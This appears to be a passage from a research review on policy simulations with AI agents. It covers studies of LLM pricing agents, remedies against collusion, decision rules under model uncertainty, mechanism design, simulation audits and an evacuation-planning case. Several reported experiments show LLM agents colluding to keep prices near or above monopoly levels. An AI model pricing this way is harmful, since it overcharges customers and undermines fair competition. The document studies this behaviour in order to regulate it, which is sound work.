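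Two studies seem to disagree about patience. Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. In the other study, making both agents myopic brought prices down to the competitive level. Theory predicts both results. Suppose any price cut leads to competitive prices for ever. With two firms, the monopoly price can then last if the discount factor is at least

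(0.412 − 0.338) / (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.39

where 0.412 is the most a firm can earn in one round by undercutting, 0.338 is its profit at the monopoly price and 0.223 is its competitive profit. A mild preference for early profit leaves the discount factor above 0.39, while a myopic agent's is zero.

This weakens the advice that a mix of patient and impatient firms offers some protection against collusion. A start-up that discounts profits by 20 percent a year and changes its prices monthly has a discount factor of about 0.985 per round. A firm would have to ignore the next round almost completely to provide the kind of protection seen in the simulation.

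The choice of measure can reverse a finding within one study. Keppo and colleagues repeated their main conditions with GPT-5-mini and report that differences between agents again weakened collusion:

| Two GPT-5-mini agents | Average price | Above competition | Share of monopoly rent at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.31 | 57% | 14% |
| Unequal patience | 2.00 | 36% | 96% |
| Unequal data | 2.09 | 42% | 83% |

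All three prices are above the monopoly price of 1.92, which is the most profitable level. Differences between the agents lowered the price, which is good for customers, but also brought it closer to 1.92. The unequal agents were far more collusive by the profit index.

In markets of four DeepSeek agents, the agents captured about 57 percent of the rent in one study and 24 percent in the other, even after conversion to the same measure, so measurement does not explain the disagreement. The studies also used different model versions, reasoning settings, prompts and lengths of history, and nobody can yet say which of these is responsible. Reasoning is an obvious candidate, but Bichler and colleagues found that prices stayed high with GPT-5.6 Terra whether or not it used reasoning, although they ran each version only once.

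### Testing the advice to diversify

Lee mainly compares markets by profit. Sellers in mixed markets captured 31 percent of the monopoly rent on average, and those in single-model markets captured 40 percent, a difference that is not statistically significant. Lee also reports prices and consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay. The table compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models. Consumer surplus is scaled so that 0 is the monopoly outcome and 100 is the competitive one.

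| Models in the market | Share of rent: mixed / single-model | Price: mixed / single-model | Consumer surplus: mixed / single-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Claude | 92% / 76% | 2.08 / 2.10 | −1 / 1 |
| Gemini, DeepSeek | 73% / 48% | 1.82 / 1.90 | 32 / 29 |
| Claude, DeepSeek | 33% / 52% | 1.56 / 1.71 | 69 / 49 |
| Gemini, GPT | 35% / 29% | 2.06 / 2.46 | 15 / −15 |
| Claude, GPT | −4% / 32% | 1.55 / 2.27 | 85 / 5 |
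| GPT, DeepSeek | −11% / 4% | 1.55 / 2.07 | 91 / 33 |
| All four | 2% / 40% | 1.41 / 2.08 | 94 / 17 |

Mixing models lowered the average price in all seven cases and left consumers better off in six. The advice to diversify therefore looks considerably better for customers than for profit. Most of the gain comes from mixes that include GPT, because the GPT-only market has the highest prices. Some of the gain would not last in a real market, because five of the 40 runs that combined GPT with Claude or DeepSeek ended with prices below cost. Among the three pairs without GPT, only the Claude and DeepSeek pair made a clear difference to consumers.

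A regulator also has to start from the existing market rather than an average. A rule that no model may serve more than half the market can help or harm consumers, depending on which model firms already use. If four firms all use Gemini and two switch to DeepSeek, the average price falls from 2.29 to 1.82. If all four use DeepSeek and two switch to Gemini, it rises from 1.51 to 1.82.

Firms might also diversify without a rule requiring it, in a way that helps only themselves. Suppose two companies each own two of the four firms and choose one model for both. Lee's results then give an empirical game between the companies. Each entry in the payoff matrix is the percentage of the monopoly rent that the row company captures on its own two firms.

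| | Other company uses Gemini | Claude | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 72 | 88 | 52 | 59 |
| **Claude** | 95 | 79 | 25 | 27 |
| **GPT** | 17 | −32 | −15 | −48 |
| **DeepSeek** | 87 | 39 | 26 | 24 |

Claude is the best response to Gemini, and Gemini is the best response to every other model. In the only equilibrium where each company sticks to one model, one uses Gemini and the other Claude. That market is diverse, yet its customers do no better than under a monopoly. The gap between 95 and 87 is small for 20 runs per market, so DeepSeek may be the best response to Gemini instead. Those two would then be the equilibrium pair, with a price of 1.82. Lee did not run markets in which three firms share a model, so the table doesn't show whether a single firm would want to switch.

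The market with all four models provides the strongest evidence for diversity. Half of its runs ended near the competitive outcome, and in the main test its profits were significantly lower than the single-model average. After correction for the seven comparisons, the difference remains significant in only one of two tests. To produce this result by regulation, an authority would have to ensure that every seller in a local market used a different provider.

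### Evidence from German petrol stations

One important check comes from real petrol markets in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that in places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. They had to infer when each station adopted it from sudden changes in how it set prices.

Keppo and colleagues take this as a sign that collusion may require similar algorithms. The finding fits their result that a language model and a different kind of program fail to coordinate. But the study compares stations with and without pricing software, so it cannot show whether two different programs would compete harder than two copies of the same one, which they would have to do for a diversity rule to work. The study also predates language-model pricing.

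Some differences between sellers may even raise prices. Brown and MacKay, whose work Lee cites, found that all sellers charge higher prices when some adopt faster pricing technology than others.

### Restricting data

The condition with unequal data is meant to support limits on data sharing, such as those in the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which restricts the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing software. But a legal restriction would apply to every firm, while in the simulation only one of the two agents lost access. That agent also lost its rival's posted prices, which are public in many online markets and would remain available under the settlement.

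Bichler and colleagues tested a restriction on both agents. In the Calvano market, two agents that could see each other's past prices set their own at about the monopoly level. Hiding those prices from both agents roughly halved the gap between their prices and the competitive price, and so did replacing the detailed history with a summary. Results varied widely across the five runs of each version, but they support the direction of the advice.

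Hiding a rival's price was less effective when the agents' setups differed. In the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, one agent set a price every round from a full history, and the other chose a range of prices from a summary. When both could see prices, the lower of their two prices averaged 0.36, the maximum allowed. When the second agent could not see its rival's price, the average fell to 0.26, more than twice the competitive level of about 0.11. That agent learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Each version ran only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

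These results also show that approving a model or its prompt would not be enough. In the same market, customers kept 95 percent of the total benefit from trade when two agents worked from summaries and updated their prices occasionally, but 15 percent when the agents set a price every round with full access to past prices.

### Warnings, penalties and a new competitor

Another approach is to target collusion directly. Garra compared three remedies for pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, using the two prompts from the GPT-4 study:

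- A warning in the prompt told agents that the market was monitored.
- A penalty reduced an agent's profit in proportion to its accumulated overcharging and the chance of detection. The agents saw the lower profit but not the formula.
- A third seller entered the market and charged random prices around the two-firm competitive price.

The table shows the agents' prices on a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price). Adding the third seller lowers the competitive price, before scaling, to 1.38.

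| Remedy | Profit-focused prompt | Price-cutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Every remedy lowered prices among agents with the profit-focused prompt, and the penalty brought their prices close to the competitive level. Agents with the price-cutting prompt already priced below that level, and their prices were slightly higher under the warning and the penalty. With seven runs per condition, this increase could be due to chance. If the increase is real, warning every seller could raise prices in markets that are already competitive.

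Studies disagree more about instructions than about enforcement. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* found that a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while an external enforcement mechanism did. The two studies used different models, wording and markets, so a regulator cannot assume that an instruction that works for one product will work for another. Firms would also have a reason to remove an effective instruction, because at a price of 1.04 each firm earns about a tenth of its competitive profit.

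Penalties do not depend on how a model interprets an instruction, but Garra's version requires the regulator to know the competitive price. Researchers can calculate that price from the demand formula in a simulation, whereas a regulator in a real market has to estimate it, and an error can make the penalty too weak. For example, a regulator who applied the two-firm benchmark of 1.47 to a market with four sellers would accept prices 11 percent above the competitive level.

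## Comparing policies when models disagree

A regulator comparing the pricing studies has to choose a policy before researchers agree on the right model. The same problem arises within a single model that has several equilibria or depends on a number nobody has measured. The regulator can work out each policy's payoff in every case the evidence allows, but still needs a rule for choosing between the policies.

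### Three decision rules

In a hypothetical example based on the short race between two AI developers, unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, payoffs are shares of the prize per round, and the evidence is consistent with a setback risk of either 0.2 or 0.7. A safety mandate that costs nothing to enforce gives each team 0.5 at either risk. Without a rule, if unsafe work becomes the norm, each team gets 1.5 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.6 at the lower risk and 1.5 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.225 at the higher one.

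Three common rules for choosing a policy are:

- Dominance: choose a policy that is at least as good as the others in every case and better in some.
- Worst case: choose the policy whose lowest payoff is highest.
- Minimax regret: for each case, work out how much each policy loses compared with the best policy for that case. Then choose the policy whose largest loss is smallest.

Regret here means the policymaker's loss from not choosing the best policy, unlike the player's regret in earlier sections. If both teams are unsafe at a risk of 0.7, each team's regret is zero because neither gains by switching alone. But the policy regret of having no rule is 0.275, because a free mandate would have given each team 0.5.

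| Cost of enforcement | Policy | Payoff at risk 0.2 | Payoff at risk 0.7 | Largest policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rule | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| 0 | Mandate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | No rule | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | Mandate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Neither policy dominates the other, whether enforcement is free or costs 0.2. When enforcement is free, the worst-case and regret rules both select the mandate. At a cost of 0.2, the worst-case rule still selects the mandate, but the regret rule selects no mandate. The regret rule switches at a cost of 0.0875 and the worst-case rule at 0.275, so between those costs the advice depends on which decision rule the regulator uses.

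Someone who maximised the average payoff would accept a mandate costing 0.2 only if the higher risk were at least 80 percent likely. Someone following the worst-case rule would accept it however unlikely the higher risk was. With two policies and two cases, the regret rule always selects the same policy as maximising the average payoff with both cases treated as equally likely, unless the two policies tie.

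Dominance requires no such judgement, but it rarely decides between policies. Suppose the regulator knew that the risk was 0.7 and was unsure only about which equilibrium the teams would reach. Without a rule, each team would get 0.5 if they settled on safe work and 0.225 if they didn't. A mandate would give each team 0.5 in both cases if enforcing it had no effect on payoffs, so it would dominate having no rule. If enforcement reduced that payoff by even 0.01, the mandate would no longer dominate, because it would do worse than no rule when the teams would have settled on safe work anyway.

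### Which cases and policies to include

The worst-case rule depends heavily on the most pessimistic case in the list. If a mandate deducts 0.3 from each team's payoff, each is left with 0.2. Unsafe teams get 0.225 at a risk of 0.7, so leaving teams alone is the better choice under this rule. If an analyst adds a risk of 0.9, at which unsafe teams get 0.075, the mandate becomes the better choice.

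The regret rule also depends on which policies are listed, even those it doesn't select. Suppose a mandate costs 0.1, and compulsory insurance would also make every team safe. At a risk of 0.7, insurers have good reason to check their customers, so the insurance scheme costs only 0.02. At a risk of 0.2, they have little reason to, so the regulator has to do the checking at a cost of 0.3.

| Policy | Payoff at risk 0.2 | Payoff at risk 0.7 | Largest regret without the insurance option | Largest regret with it |
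|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.255 |
| Mandate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Compulsory insurance | 0.2 | 0.48 | | 0.4 |

The regret rule ranks having no rule first until insurance is added as an option. It then ranks the mandate first, even though insurance itself ranks last. An analyst who uses the regret rule should therefore check whether the recommendation changes when minor options are added or dropped.

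An average across models has a different weakness, because it counts ten variants of one model as ten separate models. Many models of AI races share authors and payoff formulas, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent models. The worst-case and regret rules do not depend on how many models support each case.

Finding out which case applies is often better than refining the decision rule. In Lee's pricing simulations, switching from four Gemini sellers to a mix of Gemini and DeepSeek lowered the average price by 0.47, but switching to the mix from four DeepSeek sellers raised it by 0.31. If a regulator didn't know which of the two models the sellers used, the maximum regret would be 0.31 for requiring the mix and 0.47 for doing nothing. But a regulator can ask sellers which model they use, and requiring the mix only in Gemini markets would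 dominate both policies.

### Letting agents adapt to each policy

A comparison of policies can mislead if it assumes that agents will behave under a new rule as they did under the old one. Economists call this objection the Lucas critique. Empirical mechanism design addresses it by solving a separate empirical game for each mechanism (the set of rules under which agents interact), as in the earlier study of storage charges. The analyst then compares outcomes at the equilibria, where agents have adapted to the rules. For an auction, the analyst could compare the seller's revenue under several minimum bids.

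Wellman and colleagues describe later versions in which an algorithm generates new rules based on the results so far. The algorithm can also apply constraints, such as requiring that agents not lose by taking part.

In 2017 Brinkman and Wellman used the method to study how often a stock market should match orders. In a continuous market, an order trades as soon as it meets a compatible one. A call market collects orders and matches them at fixed intervals. Longer intervals allow better matches but give traders fewer chances to trade.

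The table shows the share of possible gains from trade that traders achieved in one setting, with 58 traders and little adverse selection. Adverse selection is the danger of trading with someone who has newer information.

| How traders behave | Continuous market | Best call market |
|---|---|---|
| Always bid what they think the asset is worth | 80% | 95% |
| Adapt their bids to each market | 83% | 93% |

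Adaptation reduced the call market's advantage from 15 percentage points to 10 but left the ranking unchanged. The advantage almost disappeared in settings with high adverse selection. The ranking also depended on the objective, because continuous markets usually kept prices closer to the asset's underlying value, except when there were many traders.

Brinkman and Wellman also tested whether their results depended on the strategy set. Most of their strategies came from research on continuous markets, so they added three that account for the time left before the next matching. At least one of the three appeared in 82 percent of the equilibria, yet the overall results barely changed. They left open whether a wider search would find call-market strategies that matter more.

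The type of agent can matter as much as the rule. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) compares continuous and batch trading in a market where AI agents trade alongside slower traders. In its first simulation, batch trading turned the slower traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 into a gain of 9.2. With Claude models as the agents, batch trading still improved the market's overall score but no longer protected the slower traders. A regulator who wanted to protect them would need to know which kind of agent was trading.

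The same approach can compare government regulations. *Agent-based Models for Analyzing Strategic Adaptations to Government Regulation* (Cheng, 2020) examined the Basel rules for banks, which critics had called counterproductive. In two models of the financial system, the rules mostly helped stability once banks had adapted to them.

Cheng also studied emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell credits that count towards their pollution limits. Trading reduced the cost of cutting pollution, but companies used it to coordinate price increases. *Cap-and-Trade Emissions Regulation*, a 2019 study of the US car market by Cheng, Engel and Wellman, likewise found that trading improved overall efficiency but left consumers with a disproportionate share of the burden. A model with fixed prices would not have shown this harm to consumers.

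An algorithm that searches many rules and keeps the one that looks best will tend to select rules whose loopholes the simulated agents haven't found, such as the spot checks in the earlier marketplace example. Before recommending the winning rule, an analyst should search for new agent strategies under that rule more thoroughly than under the others.

### Matching the audit to the claim

After their experiments with prompt layouts, Ye and colleagues propose that stronger claims should require stronger tests. They distinguish three kinds of claim:

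- Exploratory claims suggest a hypothesis or show that something could happen. Researchers should at least show that the result doesn't come from a single prompt, random seed or model.
- Mechanism claims explain why an outcome occurs. They also need tests of how the agents are specified, what they remember, how they interact, and how researchers measure the outcome.
- Policy claims predict the effect of an intervention. They need the strongest tests, because readers may take simulated effects for forecasts.

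The required strength also rises with the stakes and with how open-ended the simulation is. Since no study can test everything, Ye and colleagues suggest starting with the choices most likely to affect the claimed mechanism and trying several alternatives for each. They also recommend testing models from several companies before making claims about language models in general.

Their audit card has five steps:

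1. State the claim and the property that must survive the tests.
2. List the changes to test, and say whether each one represents a real condition or only a detail of the implementation.
3. Before seeing any results, record the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the criterion for survival.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect.
5. Classify the claim as robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

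In the researchers' experiments, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably is implementation-sensitive because it depends on prompt layout. The claim that an echo chamber forms is scope-limited because it depends on how the social network is arranged. When a change had no significant effect, they say only that they detected no sensitivity in the range they tested. They present these classifications as an illustration, not a full audit, because they had not recorded the criteria in advance.

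The second step requires judgement. Ye and colleagues treat the number of posts in an agent's feed as an implementation detail, but for a regulator considering a limit on feed length, that number is what the policy would set. Although the card allows for this by making relevance depend on the stated claim, two researchers could classify the same result differently.

For policy advice, the ranking of policies is usually the result that should hold across models. Rankings can be more stable than the effects behind them. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* tested five behavioural rules in a game where agents contribute to a common project, using 268 combinations of model and wording. The same rule ranked first in every random sample of only eight combinations. But even with samples of 40, conclusions about whether each rule had an effect matched the full results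 only 80 percent of the time.

Some wordings of the same inequality-aversion rule moved contributions in opposite directions. Sampling more combinations makes an estimate more precise but doesn't extend the conclusion to models and wordings outside the set.

How a simulation represents a policy also needs testing. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* warns that researchers may reduce a real intervention, such as a higher chance of an audit, to a sentence in the prompt. The simulation can then show an effect the real policy wouldn't have, or miss one it would have.

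Some published policy advice goes beyond what its simulations support. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of trading agent: those that exploit price differences, those that manipulate the market and those that follow the herd. Herd-followers caused the most frequent but shortest periods of market stress, and manipulators caused the fewest but longest. Zheng concludes that the results favour rules aimed at particular behaviours over uniform limits on trading, but these findings compare types of trader rather than types of rule. Testing the advice would require simulating both kinds of rule and letting the traders adapt, since a manipulator might learn to pass as a herd-follower.

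Critics of such audits usually object that every research method is sensitive to its assumptions and that full audits take too many resources. Ye and colleagues reply that this sensitivity is why other fields developed standard checks, and that exploratory work needs only modest ones. A more serious problem is that their list of design choices doesn't separately include missing strategies or the choice among equilibria, either of which can reverse the policy advice.

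### Sixteen months with emergency planners

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* describes in unusual detail how officials used such a simulation. Li, Das and Shirado worked with a university's emergency team from May 2024 to August 2025, mainly with five of its members.

The project began with a simulation of how 100 students would spread misinformation during a lockdown. The planners doubted that anyone could check the results, partly because much of the real communication happens in private channels. The researchers then simulated an evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, an event they could observe.

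Early versions of the simulation left out people with disabilities and students' families, and the planners noticed both omissions when they saw the crowd. At the real ceremony in May 2025, the worst congestion formed where students went to find their relatives, which showed how much families mattered. The final version had about 13,000 agents. A language model made their decisions, and fixed rules controlled their movement.

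One planner said the simulation matched the 20 minutes people normally take to leave, which persuaded the team to use it for emergencies. In a severe-weather scenario, moving the volunteer coordinators made little difference, but opening an extra exit cut the time needed to evacuate 80 percent of the crowd by 23 percent. The exit also helped in a bomb-threat scenario, unless the threat was near it. Opening it every time would therefore not match or beat the existing procedure in every scenario, but opening it only when the threat is elsewhere might.

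The exit went to a formal feasibility review. The team adopted two other changes, which were to train coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones, and to use different procedures for different emergencies. Li, Das and Shirado conclude that simulations are most likely to be worth the effort under three conditions:

- A similar event recurs, so that people can compare the simulation with it.
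- The officials have the authority to make the changes being tested.
- They can describe the results in practical terms, such as evacuation time.

AI races meet none of these conditions well. Pricing software comes closer, because markets produce prices every day and competition authorities have some power to intervene.

The study covers one institution, and the researchers' close work with the planners may have made adoption more likely. Matching an ordinary exit is also weak evidence of how frightened people would behave, and nobody has tested whether the new procedures make evacuations safer.

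### What regulators have done

Public examples of a regulator basing a decision on simulated AI agents are hard to find, although some use may be unpublished. Regulators are interested in the agents themselves, however. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* examines competition in the AI agents sector. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by four UK regulators published that October, covers their current work and how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

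The closest established practice is merger simulation, though it simulates firms rather than AI agents. It estimates how prices would change if two companies combined. *Not All Simulations Are Alike* (Andrews and Ormosi, 2026) reviews 22 such models cited in 16 European Commission decisions from 2000 to 2018. The Commission and the merging companies disagreed more about model design over time.

Models estimated statistically from market data generally predicted smaller price increases than calibrated models, whose parameters analysts set to match a few known figures. When both sides used statistical estimates, their predictions tended to converge. This suggests that better data can reduce disagreement between models' predictions, but authorities have far less data on AI agents than on established markets. A citation doesn't show how much a model influenced a decision, because the Commission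 also considers other evidence.

Financial institutions have mostly treated agent-based models as research:

- According to *Regulation of Systemic Risk Through Contributory Endogenous Agent-Based Modeling*, the US Office of Financial Research began to explore them as a way to measure threats to the whole financial system.
- The International Monetary Fund published a model of the banking system by Chan-Lau (2017), in *ABBA*, as a working paper. A notice on it describes such papers as research in progress that doesn't necessarily represent the Fund's views.

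In public health, the Institute of Medicine's *Assessing the Use of Agent-Based Models for Tobacco Regulation* (2015) found no accepted set of best practices for using behavioural models to guide policy. A regulator that wanted to rely on simulated AI agents would therefore have had few established procedures to borrow from that field.

### The case for simulation

Officials often have to decide without a model, and informal judgement also rests on assumptions about who will do what. Building a simulation requires writing those assumptions down. Han and colleagues published their payoff formulas, so anyone can see that the setback risk is missing from the Conditionally Safe strategy and work out how much the omission matters. The same mistake could go unnoticed in an official's informal judgement about an AI race.

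Even a poor simulation can prompt officials to share knowledge they wouldn't otherwise think to mention. The evacuation planners, for example, hadn't mentioned family reunions until they saw a simulation without them. Such details hadn't come up in their usual discussions around a map, a method that one planner said treats everyone as a "blank human".

Simulations can also rule out an explanation. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* tests whether cooperation spreads from person to person. Some behavioural rules changed contributions in the first period, before the agents had seen what anyone else did, so imitation could not have caused that change. This matters for policy because a campaign that relies on people copying each other would fail if they were responding to something else.

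The case for using simulation is strongest when it adds to other evidence. If officials mistake a fluent simulated crowd for a forecast, they may become more confident without making better decisions. The evacuation study had no comparison group of planners without the simulation, so it can't show whether the simulation improved decisions. Future projects could test this by having some teams plan with a simulation and others without one, then comparing their plans in the same drill.
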